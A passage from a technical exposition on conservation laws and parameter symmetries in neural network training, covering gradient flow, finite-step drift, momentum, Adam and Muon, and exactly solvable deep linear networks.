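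There is a subtlety here, because a field that is not a gradient may become one after multiplication by a suitable function. With a single row, dividing $(q, -p)$ by $p^2 + q^2$ gives the gradient of an angle (with a minus sign), and that angle would be conserved. But the rotation symmetry moves four rows at once. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, worked out what it does imply. If row $k$ has length $r_k$ and points at angle $\phi_k$, then

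$$\sum_k r_k^2\,\dot\phi_k = 0 .$$

Each term has the form of an angular momentum, and the terms sum to zero. One row can turn by any amount, provided that others turn the opposite way to compensate. Similarly, a car's wheels prevent it from moving sideways at any instant, but a driver can move it a metre to the side by going back and forth, so the restriction on the car's velocity does not permanently restrict its position.

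The theorem of Kunin and colleagues is consistent with this. It gives a conserved quantity, $\theta\cdot v(\theta)$, for every symmetry that meets a certain extra condition, and the rotation meets it. But a rotation moves every point at right angles to its position, so $\theta\cdot v(\theta)$ is zero everywhere and its conservation doesn't constrain training.

Unlike mechanics, gradient flow leaves no choice of starting velocity. A planet can start with any angular momentum and then keeps it, but under gradient flow the total angular momentum associated with a rotation symmetry is always zero. Deriving the laws from a Lagrangian adds nothing here, since Zhao and colleagues show that the zero-mass limit is just $\nabla L\cdot v = 0$. Training with momentum allows any starting velocity again, and the conservation laws derived in *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) can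 involve velocity and time as well as the weights.

Nguyen and Montúfar conclude that every conservation law comes from a symmetry and that independent laws come from independent symmetries, though the converse can fail. If $h$ stays constant for every dataset, then $\nabla h$ is perpendicular to every possible gradient, so moving the weights along $\nabla h$ leaves the loss unchanged. (These symmetries may be partial, meaning that the motion along $\nabla h$ can run off to infinity in finite time.) Zhao, Walters and Yu's survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) had left open whether all conserved quantities originate from known symmetries. They do all originate from symmetries, but some of those symmetries may not be known yet.

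Because of the missing law, the conserved quantities don't fully determine where training ends. Suppose the $2\times2$ network learns the function $f(x) = 2x$ from balanced starting weights. At the end, $UV^\top = 2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and $U^\top U = V^\top V$. So $U = V = \sqrt2\,R$, where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. The three laws fix the lengths of the columns and the angle between them, but not their overall orientation, which can only be found by following the training. In the two-weight network, the single law was enough to determine the end point.

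### Why a law must hold for every dataset

By definition, a conservation law must hold for every dataset. Without this requirement the subject would be almost trivial, because any smooth flow in $D$ dimensions has $D-1$ independent constants of motion near any point where it is not at rest. We can construct them by placing a small $(D-1)$-dimensional patch across the flow and labelling each trajectory by the coordinates of the point where it crosses the patch. These coordinates are constant along the trajectory, but evaluating them requires tracing the trajectory back to the patch, which means solving the dynamics. They therefore fail the first of the four tests, much as the Onsager–Machlup functional did.

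Requiring the same function to work for every dataset removes nearly all of these. The remaining laws still hold if the data change during training, because a quantity that is constant under each dataset separately stays constant when one dataset replaces another. This matters because engineers usually train on a different small batch of examples at each step.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, found a way to count the laws that remain. At a given point in parameter space, each dataset pushes the weights in some direction, and the gradient of a conserved function has to be perpendicular to all of these directions. That alone gives an upper limit on the number of laws, but the limit may be too generous for the reason that the car illustrates. Suppose one dataset produces the field of directions $\chi_1$ and another produces $\chi_2$. Follow $\chi_1$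 for a short time, then $\chi_2$, then go back along $\chi_1$ and back along $\chi_2$. The weights generally do not return exactly to where they began, and for short moves the displacement is proportional to the Lie bracket,

$$[\chi_1, \chi_2] = (\partial\chi_1)\,\chi_2 - (\partial\chi_2)\,\chi_1 ,$$

where $\partial\chi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\chi$. A function that is constant along both fields must be constant along this displacement too. One therefore adds the brackets to the list of directions, then the brackets of those with the original fields, and continues until nothing new appears. The result is the Lie algebra that the fields generate. If the number of directions it contains is the same at all nearby points, then

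$$\text{number of independent laws} = D - \dim(\text{generated Lie algebra at } \theta).$$

"Independent" means that the gradients of the laws are linearly independent, so the square of a law does not count as another one.

In the two-weight network, the gradient lies along $(b, a)$ for every dataset, so there is $2 - 1 = 1$ law. The $2\times2$ linear network has eight weights. Its gradients span four directions and the brackets add a fifth, so there are $8 - 5 = 3$ laws. Symmetries need to be perpendicular only to the gradients, so there are $8 - 4 = 4$ of them. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, in general, the number of symmetries exceeds the number of laws by exactly the number of directions that the brackets add.

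For two-layer networks, Marcotte and colleagues used the formula to show that the known conservation laws are the only ones. A ReLU network without biases has exactly one law for each hidden unit, provided that no unit has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights at zero and no two units switch on along the same boundary. In a two-layer linear network, $U^\top U - V^\top V$ gives all the laws, except at exceptional weight settings. For deeper networks, they had only numerical evidence, from a program that counted the laws for selected architectures and found no others.

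The count can also turn up laws that nobody would have guessed. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, describe a network with a single number as input and two residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its own input:

$$y = x + u\,\sigma(vx), \qquad f(x) = y + s\,\sigma(ty),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Take all four weights to be positive. For negative $x$ the output is just $x$, and for positive $x$ it is $(1+uv)(1+st)\,x$. Every dataset therefore pushes the weights along the same curve, and there must be $4 - 1 = 3$ laws. The rescaling symmetries account for $u^2 - v^2$ and $s^2 - t^2$. The formula does not supply the third, but in this case one can find it by hand:

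$$\tfrac12u^2 + \ln(u+v) - \tfrac12s^2 - \ln(s+t).$$

Both halves of this expression grow at the same rate, proportional to $(1+uv)(1+st)$, so their difference stays constant. The extra law depends on the input being a single number. Marcotte and colleagues numerically counted the laws for a network with two residual blocks and inputs of more than one dimension, and found only those of the separate blocks.

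### Residual blocks and attention

Residual connections and attention layers are standard in large networks, so it matters whether the laws still hold in them. A residual block has the same laws as the same block without the residual connection. It computes $x + g(\theta, x)$ instead of $g(\theta, x)$, and the added $x$ does not depend on the weights, so the derivatives with respect to the weights are the same. The 2025 paper also proves that placing a block inside a deep residual network creates no new laws that involve only that block's weights.

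However, residual connections remove some conservation laws. In a plain deep ReLU network, a hidden layer sits between the last matrix of one two-layer block and the first matrix of the next, and each unit in that layer has a rescaling law. A residual network adds a copy of the block's input to the signal between those two matrices. Rescaling the matrices doesn't rescale the copy, so the symmetry is lost. Marcotte and colleagues prove, for convolutional residual networks under mild conditions, that no function of these two matrices alone is conserved.

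An attention layer lets each position in a text draw on information from the others. Two matrices, $Q$ and $K$, determine how much each position draws on every other, and two more, $V$ and $O$, determine what information passes between them. The output depends on these matrices only through the products $Q^\top K$ and $V^\top O$, just as the output of a two-layer linear network depends only on the product of its weight matrices. Marcotte and colleagues show that gradient flow on a layer with a single attention head conserves $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ and $VV^\top - OO^\top$ and that, in general, there are no other independent conserved quantities. For example, a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096 has about 2.1 million weights and 16,512 independent conserved quantities, just under 0.8 per cent of the number of weights.

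Practical models use many heads side by side. The same quantities stay constant in each head, but the 2025 paper could not establish that there are no others. Nguyen and Montúfar have since proved that there are none. They also cover grouped-query attention, in which several query matrices share one key matrix to save memory. In this case, gradient flow conserves the sum of the query matrices' Gram matrices minus the Gram matrix of the shared key matrix. They point out that an earlier proof for the many-headed case skipped the step of showing that every other conserved function can be written in terms of the known ones.

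They also obtained a complete list for a class of deep networks in which each unit raises its input to a fixed power $k$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^k$, so the conserved quantity becomes $\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - k\|w_{\text{out}}\|^2$, with any bias counted among the incoming weights. They know of no other deep architecture with a complete list. Even deep linear networks, which are much simpler, still lack one, because the method requires that the function of the whole network determine the function of each layer, and a product of matrices does not determine its factors.

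### A thousand laws for 794,000 weights

A ReLU network for recognising handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a $28\times28$ image), 1,000 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases. It would then have $(784 + 10)\times 1{,}000 = 794{,}000$ weights. The theorem for two-layer ReLU networks gives it 1,000 conservation laws, which leaves 793,000 dimensions in which the data can move the weights. If the outputs pass through a softmax, the sum of each hidden unit's outgoing weights also stays constant, which adds another 1,000 laws. In both cases, the laws remove well under one per cent of the dimensions.

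The conserved quantities restrict the function even less. Multiplying a hidden unit's outgoing weights $u$ by $\lambda > 0$ and dividing its incoming weights $v$ by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. If neither $u$ nor $v$ is zero, the quantity $\lambda^2\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2/\lambda^2$ rises steadily from minus infinity to plus infinity as $\lambda$ grows from zero, so it takes every value exactly once. So, as with two weights, the network can still compute every function it could compute without these constraints, whatever the 1,000 rescaling constants are.

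A conservation law may still exclude some functions because the weights move continuously. If a network has one output, each $u$ is a single number and $u^2 = \|v\|^2 + c$ for some constant $c$. When $c$ is positive, $u$ can never change sign, just as $a$ could not in the two-weight network. A network with one hidden unit of this kind and a positive $u$ will never learn a function with negative values. This restriction matters much less in a wide network, which usually starts with many units of each sign.

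The linear network of the same size has far more conservation laws, 479,179 by Marcotte and colleagues' formula, but they still do not determine where training ends. If the data determine the best linear function uniquely, the weights that produce it form a set of 786,160 dimensions, so at least 306,981 dimensions of possible end points remain after all the laws are applied. The laws do give some information about which region of this set training will reach. Zhao and colleagues found that common ways of choosing the starting weights confine the conserved quantities to a narrow range, so gradient flow explores only a small part of the minimum.

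### Laws that come from the data

Real datasets often have symmetries. For example, engineers often add shifted or rotated copies of each image so that the network learns to treat them alike. A quantity might stay constant for all datasets with such a symmetry even if it changes for others. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth looked for such conservation laws in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) and found that whether they exist depends on the loss.

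Their simplest example is the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$. With arbitrary data it has no conservation laws at all, because its gradients can point in any direction. Now let every example appear three times, with its inputs shifted cyclically and its label unchanged. The squared error depends on the inputs only through the averages of $x_i$, $x_ix_j$ and $yx_i$. After the shifts, all three inputs have the same average, the same average square and the same average product with the label, and all pairs of inputs have the same average product. Split the weights into their common average and the remainder $w_\perp$, which adds up to zero. The remainder then obeys

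$$\dot w_\perp = -2\beta\, w_\perp ,$$

where $\beta$ is a number that depends on the data. It shrinks or grows without turning, so its direction stays constant, and with it the ratio

$$\frac{w_1 - w_2}{w_1 + w_2 - 2w_3} .$$

The three-position symmetry has produced a continuous one, since the loss now stays the same when $w_\perp$ rotates by any angle in its plane. Under gradient flow, a rotation symmetry makes the sum of angular momenta zero. Here the sum has only one term, so the angle of $w_\perp$ cannot change. This is why a conservation law exists here and not in the $2\times2$ network.

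This law applies directly to the function, because in this model different weights always give different functions. But it has little effect on the outcome, because $\beta$ is positive and $w_\perp$ shrinks towards zero unless every input has all three components equal. The law describes how the asymmetric part of the function disappears, which leaves no direction to conserve by the end of training.

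To test the law, Galley and colleagues drew four random points with random labels, expanded them to twelve by shifting, and made six training runs of 150 steps by ordinary gradient descent. The ratio stayed constant to almost machine precision. Without the shifted copies, it changed by several orders of magnitude more. This is a weaker test of robustness than it may appear, because with a learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $w_\perp$ by $1 - 2\eta\beta$. That leaves its direction unchanged, so finite steps could not have broken the law in this model.

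A second, more demanding experiment used a small attention layer without the usual softmax and approximated an average over all rotations of the input with 4,096 random rotations. The theory predicts that the space spanned by the columns of the layer's weight matrices stays fixed. The space moved, but by several orders of magnitude less than in training without the rotated copies.

Symmetry in the data yields fewer conserved quantities with the losses commonly used for classification. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$. Its expansion in powers of $yf(x)$ has infinitely many terms, so it depends on averages of arbitrarily high powers of the inputs. These averages can differ between data that are symmetric under only three shifts and data that are symmetric under a full circle of rotations. Galley and colleagues prove that for such losses, with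 a finite group of symmetries and almost any starting weights, symmetric data add no conservation laws to those that hold for every dataset.

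## What real optimisers do to the conserved quantities

The conservation laws hold exactly for gradient flow, but engineers train networks with steps of finite size. The factor $1 - \eta^2e^2$, by which each such step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ in the two-weight network, contains the square of the learning rate for a general reason. Let $h$ be any quantity that gradient flow conserves, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. One step changes $h$ by

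$$h(\theta - \eta g) - h(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla h\cdot g + \tfrac12\eta^2\, g^\top(\nabla^2 h)\,g + \dots$$

The first term is zero, since that is what makes $h$ a conserved quantity. If $h$ is linear, like the sum of the weights from a hidden unit to a softmax, all the other terms are zero too and finite steps preserve the law exactly. For the rescaling law of a ReLU unit, the second term is the last one, and $\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2$ changes by

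$$\eta^2\left(\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\right).$$

In the two-weight network the smaller weight always has the larger gradient, so finite steps bring the two weights closer in size. Halving the learning rate divides the drift per step by four, but training then needs twice as many steps, so the total drift only halves. When the weights start at $(\sqrt3, 0)$, $a^2 - b^2$ falls by about 7 per cent over training with $\eta = 0.1$, and by about 0.6 per cent with $\eta = 0.01$.

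Marcotte and colleagues turned this expansion into a bound for training on random batches. After $k$ steps with learning rates $\eta_0, \dots, \eta_{k-1}$, the expected drift satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(\theta_k) - h(\theta_0)| \le \tfrac12 C_h C_L\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\eta_i^2 ,$$

where $C_h$ limits the second derivatives of $h$ and $C_L$ the average squared length of the gradient. Random batches cause no drift at first order in $\eta$, because the laws hold for every dataset and therefore for every batch. With a constant learning rate the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. It stays finite if the learning rate falls like $1/k$. The weak point is $C_L$, because nothing guarantees in general that the gradients of a deep network stay bounded.

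To test the bound, they trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, with ten runs of 50 steps at each rate. They tracked the difference between the squared norms of the two convolutional layers in the first residual block. The relative drift grew with a slope proportional to the square of the learning rate. The query and key matrices in the first attention head of a transformer trained on film reviews showed the same scaling, with eight runs at each rate. These runs confirm the form of the bound, but they are very short and use low learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, which is common for image networks, gradients of the same size would cause 400 times as much drift per step as at 0.005.

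### Predicting the drift in a VGG network

Kunin and colleagues used that higher rate to train VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 18 million weights, for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. With a batch size of 256, this takes about 39,000 steps. In addition to the usual gradient update, they used weight decay, which multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step.

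Each of the three kinds of law then turns into a rule for how the quantity changes. Let $S$ be the sum of a hidden unit's weights to the softmax, $N$ the squared norm of the weights into a batch-normalised unit, and $D$ the rescaling difference $\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} S &\leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,S, \\ N &\leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2 N + \eta^2\|g\|^2, \\ D &\leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2 D + \eta^2\left(\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\right). \end{aligned}$$

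The second rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every step against it makes them longer, and without weight decay the norm can only grow. The quantity in the third rule can rise or fall, because either gradient may be the longer one. Here $g$ is the gradient of the batch, and its average squared length exceeds that of the full gradient by the variance of the batch noise, so smaller batches make $N$ grow faster.

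Kunin and colleagues worked mainly with continuous-time versions of these rules, derived from a corrected form of gradient flow. They describe the agreement with the measured curves as nearly perfect but give no figure for the error. With batch normalisation, the network has 12,751 of these quantities, less than 0.1 per cent of the number of weights.

The agreement tests a real forecast only for $S$. After 39,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the rule for $S$ puts the sum at about 68, 14 or 2 per cent of its starting value for $\lambda$ of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001, without using the images. The curves for $N$ and $D$ used gradient norms that the researchers recorded during the same training run. Given those norms, the step-by-step rules are algebraic identities, so the close match mostly confirms that the continuous approximation is good. Only the law for $S$ passes the first of the four tests, whether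 one can derive the result without solving the dynamics.

There is one prediction about $N$ that needs no recorded gradients. If the growth from finite steps and the shrinkage from weight decay come into balance, then $\eta^2\|g\|^2 \approx 2\eta\lambda N$. Each step then turns the weight vector by an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\sqrt N} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

radians. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ this is about 0.8 degrees, whatever the dataset. Gradient flow has no counterpart to this result, which exists only because finite steps and weight decay both break the conservation law.

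Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, weight decay alone doesn't eliminate any conservation law. If $h(\theta)$ is constant without decay, then $h(e^{\lambda t}\theta)$ is constant with it. For a quadratic law, this means that $h(\theta)$ shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, a training run as long as the VGG one would reduce any initial imbalance between layers to about 2 per cent of its original size. So weight decay keeps the law in a modified form but gradually removes the trace of the starting weights that would otherwise remain at the end point.

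### Momentum

As in the action for training with momentum, the weights have a mass $m = \eta(1+\rho)/2$ and a friction $\mu = 1-\rho$. The softmax symmetry still prevents the gradient from changing the sum $S$, so

$$m\ddot S + \mu\dot S = 0,$$

and the constant quantity is now $m\dot S + \mu S$, which involves the velocity. Other laws depend explicitly on time. The rotation symmetry of the $2\times2$ linear network, which gave no law under gradient flow, now gives one, because its total angular momentum multiplied by $e^{\mu t/m}$ stays constant. But the rescaling laws are lost, since the kinetic energy does not share the rescaling symmetry. On balance, Marcotte and colleagues report, momentum generally leaves fewer laws than gradient flow.

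Adding weight decay turns the equation for $S$ into that of a mass on a spring, $m\ddot S + \mu\dot S + \lambda S = 0$. The sum should oscillate through zero if $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-\rho)^2/(2\eta(1+\rho))$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.026 for the usual $\rho$ of 0.9, which is far more decay than engineers normally apply, but only 0.00025 for a $\rho$ of 0.99. In VGG-16, Kunin and colleagues saw the sum decay smoothly at $\rho = 0.9$ and oscillate at $\rho = 0.99$. This is a good test of the theory because one would not expect the oscillation from looking at the loss.

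### A symmetry that training does not share

Multiplying the weights into a batch-normalised unit by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged, but it can change the course of training. Tanaka and Kunin trained two copies of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, one of which started with rescaled weights. Both began with the same loss, and their loss curves then separated.

The reason is that the gradient scales the opposite way to the weights. If the weights are twice as long, the gradient is half as long, so a step turns them by only a quarter of the angle. In general the direction of the weights changes as if the learning rate were $\eta/r^2$, where $r$ is their length. Under gradient flow $r$ stays constant. With finite steps, $r^2$ grows at the rate $\eta\|g\|^2$, and $\|g\| = \|g_1\|/r$, where $g_1$ is the gradient at the same weights rescaled to length one. Solving for $r$ gives

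$$r^4(t) = r^4(0) + 2\eta\int_0^t\|g_1\|^2\,d\tau ,$$

so the learning rate is in effect divided by the square root of the accumulated squared gradients. Some optimisers do this deliberately. With weight decay, old gradients gradually drop out of the total, and Tanaka and Kunin show that the formula then has the same form as in RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each step by the root of a running average of squared gradients. Momentum strengthens the effect. It multiplies the integral by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)^3$, which is 1,900 for $\rho = 0.9$, although this raises $r^2$ by a factor of at most 44 because of the square root.

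One experiment tested whether the effect matters by training VGG-11 on Tiny ImageNet with and without resetting each filter's norm to its initial value after every step. At a learning rate of about 0.001, resetting the norms made almost no difference. At about 0.03, the networks whose norms could grow reached higher test accuracy. These runs used a constant learning rate, so part of the advantage may be that growing norms slow training towards the end, which a learning rate schedule could also do. But with strong momentum, the networks with free norms also did better in runs that already had scheduled drops in the learning rate.

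This bears on the fourth test, whether a principle is informative about the function the network learns. The length of these weights has no effect on the function at any given moment, but its drift affects which function the network reaches. The failure of the conservation law therefore explains more about the outcome here than the law does.

### Adam and Muon

Adam departs further from gradient flow. If one removes its averaging over past steps and trains on the whole dataset at once, it moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient:

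$$\dot\theta = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L).$$

The two-weight network still has a conserved quantity, $|a| - |b|$, because $|a|$ and $|b|$ increase or decrease together at the same speed. Weights that start at $(\sqrt3, 0)$ now end near $(2.52, 0.79)$ instead of $(2, 1)$.

Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conservation laws in larger two-layer linear networks. They drew random weights, generated many possible gradients, and counted the independent directions that the sign vectors spanned. In every configuration they tried except the one with two weights, the count equalled the number of weights, which rules out a conservation law. This is numerical evidence from selected sizes rather than a theorem, but it is stronger than such evidence often is, because sampling can only undercount the directions and the count reached its maximum. They report the same result for an attention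 layer.

The conservation laws fail under sign descent because they rely on large and small gradient entries cancelling, and sign descent discards the entries' sizes. In a problem with 200 classes, for example, the gradient for a single image with respect to an active hidden unit's outgoing weights has one negative entry, for the correct class, and 199 positive ones that together cancel it, so gradient descent leaves the softmax sum, the total of these weights, unchanged. Sign descent raises one weight by $\eta$ and lowers the other 199 by $\eta$, so the sum falls by $198\eta$ in one step.

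Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, takes each matrix of averaged gradients, keeps its singular vectors and sets all its nonzero singular values close to one. Applied to the output layer without weight decay, it preserves the softmax sum, because each column of the gradient matrix sums to zero and the columns of the modified matrix are linear combinations of those columns. In practice, engineers usually train the output layer with Adam instead.

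The rescaling laws do not survive Muon either. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit, outgoing weights $u$ and incoming weights $v$, and ignore the averaging over past steps. A matrix with a single column has one singular value, so Muon just normalises the two gradients:

$$\dot u = -\frac{Gv}{\|Gv\|}, \qquad \dot v = -\frac{G^\top u}{\|G^\top u\|} ,$$

where $G$ again holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the product $uv^\top$. Different datasets can turn $\dot u$ and $\dot v$ almost independently of each other. The only restriction is that $u\cdot\dot u$ and $v\cdot\dot v$ must have the same sign. If $u$ or $v$ has more than one entry, the possible velocities span the whole space and nothing can be constant for every dataset. With one entry each, Muon reduces to sign descent and conserves $|a| - |b|$.

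Developers train most large language models with Adam or its relatives, so the 16,512 conserved quantities of the attention head in the previous section are probably not even approximately constant when such a model trains. A theory that assumes balanced layers because gradient flow preserves balance therefore needs a separate argument to apply to these models. The symmetries still hold, since they are properties of the network and the loss, and every gradient that Adam uses is perpendicular to the symmetry directions.

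### Neurons that cannot split

One symmetry constrains Adam and Muon as well. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A swap is discrete, so it has no direction $v(\theta)$ and gives no conservation law of the kind discussed so far. But the common optimisers treat all hidden units alike, so relabelling the units before a step has the same effect as relabelling them afterwards. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) call this property permutation equivariance and derive a constraint from it in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*.

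They treat each neuron as a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. Write the learning rule as $x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta U_i$, and suppose that changing the neurons by some distance changes the updates by at most $K$ times that distance. Now swap neurons $i$ and $j$. This moves the whole configuration by $\sqrt2\,\|x_i - x_j\|$ and, by equivariance, changes the list of updates by $\sqrt2\,\|U_i - U_j\|$. Hence $\|U_i - U_j\| \le K\|x_i - x_j\|$, and the distance $d$ between the two neurons becomes a new distance $d'$ with

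$$(1-\eta K)\,d \le d' \le (1+\eta K)\,d .$$

The upper limit means identical neurons stay identical at any learning rate, which is one reason engineers start training from random weights. The lower limit means distinct neurons cannot merge in one step if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $1/K$. More generally, below this critical rate each step deforms the set of neurons continuously and reversibly, so a set that starts as a closed loop remains one. Above it, neurons may merge, which leaves the network with fewer effective parameters. For gradient descent, $K$ is roughly the sharpness of the loss, meaning its steepest curvature.

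The result holds for any architecture or loss that meets the conditions, but it rules out rather little. A real network has finitely many neurons, and the topology of a finite set is just the number of distinct points in it. Two neurons can also come very close without merging. At half the critical rate, the inequality allows the distance between them to halve at every step, so after 50 steps it could be $10^{15}$ times smaller. The network would then compute practically the same function as if they had merged.

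Yang and colleagues' theory covers Adam, but the critical rate for Adam may be very low. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Without Adam's averaging, a tiny change in a gradient entry near zero can completely reverse the update, and $K$ can then be up to $10^8$ times the sharpness. Muon has a similar problem when a singular value is close to zero. The claim that identical neurons stay identical is safer because it depends only on equivariance.

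### Symmetry as a unifying principle

Liu Ziyin, who co-wrote that work, makes a much broader claim with other colleagues in a 2025 position paper, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*. They propose that the breaking and restoration of parameter symmetries underlie the stages of learning, the complexity of the resulting model and the formation of its internal representations. By "breaking" they mean that the weights themselves stop being symmetric, whereas in Tanaka and Kunin's work the learning rule fails to respect a symmetry of the loss. For example, a network with two identical neurons is in a symmetric state, because swapping them changes nothing, and it is equivalent to a smaller network. If the two neurons become different, they break the symmetry and the network gains capacity.

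In the two-weight network, changing the sign of both weights leaves $ab$ unchanged, and $(0, 0)$ is the only state that this operation doesn't move. The symmetry therefore makes the gradient zero there, whatever the data, so training can stall nearby. Weight decay adds $\tfrac12\lambda(a^2 + b^2)$ to the loss, which makes the curvatures at $(0,0)$ $\lambda + s$ and $\lambda - s$. If $s$ is positive and smaller than $\lambda$, both curvatures are positive and the network settles at zero. If $s$ is larger than $\lambda$, the symmetric state is unstable and training ends with $ab = s - \lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ above $s$ then brings both weights back to zero, which restores the symmetry and removes the connection.

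This is a real transition, and the state at which it happens can be identified in advance from the symmetry. Whether it happens depends on how $s$ compares with $\lambda$, and $s$ comes from the data. In a network with many such pairs of weights, the symmetry is the same for every pair, so it cannot determine which pair leaves zero first. The proposal therefore explains why very different networks have similar plateaus and contain simpler networks, but predicting the order and timing of what a network learns also requires the statistics of its training data.

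## Linear networks, whose training can be solved exactly

In a deep linear network, the statistics of the data give both the order and the timing of learning. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them, so that $f(x) = W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$. It can compute only what a single matrix could. Simon and colleagues list these networks among the solvable cases of learning theory, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

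A deep linear network's output is linear in the input but not in the weights, which are what training changes. In the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$, the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Both weights therefore change slowly when they are small, and speed each other up as they grow. A network with a single weight matrix has no such feedback, so with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance its error shrinks exponentially from the start, without plateaus.

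### Two modes, one after the other

Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$. Let the inputs be whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and each has an average square of one. Gradient flow on half the average squared error is then

$$\dot W_1 = W_2^\top(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \dot W_2 = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

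where $\Sigma$ holds the average products of outputs and inputs. Every weight affects every other, but better coordinates separate them. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength $s$. Here one mode links the sums, since $y_1 + y_2 = 3(x_1 + x_2)$, and has strength 3. The other links the differences, since $y_1 - y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and has strength 1.

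Saxe and colleagues assume an aligned start, in which each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. The modes then never interact. Each has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second, and these obey the equations of the two-weight network. Let $z = ab$ be the strength that the network has given a mode so far. As before, it changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - z)$, which $z$ alone does not determine. The conservation law supplies what is missing. If $\delta = b^2 - a^2$ is constant, then $(a^2+b^2)^2 = \delta^2 + 4z^2$, and

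$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4z^2}\,(s - z).$$

For balanced layers with $a = b$, $\delta$ is zero and this becomes $dz/dt = 2z(s-z)$, the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. From a starting strength $z_0$ its solution is

$$z(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/z_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

so the mode reaches half its final strength at time $\ln(s/z_0 - 1)/(2s)$.

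If both modes start at 0.001, the strong one reaches half strength at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.01 these are roughly steps 133 and 345. The loss is $\tfrac12(3-z_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1-z_2)^2$. It stays near 5 for a while, drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the first mode, and later falls to zero. Between the drops, the network has learned what the two outputs have in common but hardly distinguishes them, so both are close to $1.5(x_1 + x_2)$.

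A smaller initial value $z_0$ makes the steps sharper. The weak mode takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its strength, however small $z_0$ is. But every tenfold reduction in $z_0$ delays the strong mode by 0.38 and the weak one by 1.15, so the gap between them grows. The loss therefore has long plateaus and sudden drops, even though the equation is smooth.

Deriving the timing requires using the conservation law to remove one variable and then solving an ordinary differential equation, so the timing fails the first of the four tests, even though the solution fits on one line. Finding where training ends takes less work. Saxe and colleagues note that every local minimum of the loss is global, and that every other resting point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some direction. If the hidden layer can hold only some of the modes, the only stable outcome is the one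 with the strongest modes. With a single hidden unit, the network above would stay at $1.5(x_1+x_2)$ permanently.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights. The task had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a five-level tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and one with tanh units, though they warned that the tanh result probably depends on the task. In such data the strongest modes are the broadest categories, so the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses deep linear networks to model how people acquire concepts.

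### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption of whitened inputs is the easiest to weaken. If a mode's input pattern has variance $c$ and is uncorrelated with the other modes' patterns, the balanced equation becomes $dz/dt = 2z(s - cz)$. The final strength is then $s/c$, but $s$ still sets the speed. For example, a network learns a slope of 1 on an input with variance 4 ($s = 4$) before a slope of 3 on an input with variance 1 ($s = 3$). If the patterns are correlated, the modes affect one another and the formula fails. Saxe and colleagues found that the patterns are nearly uncorrelated in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

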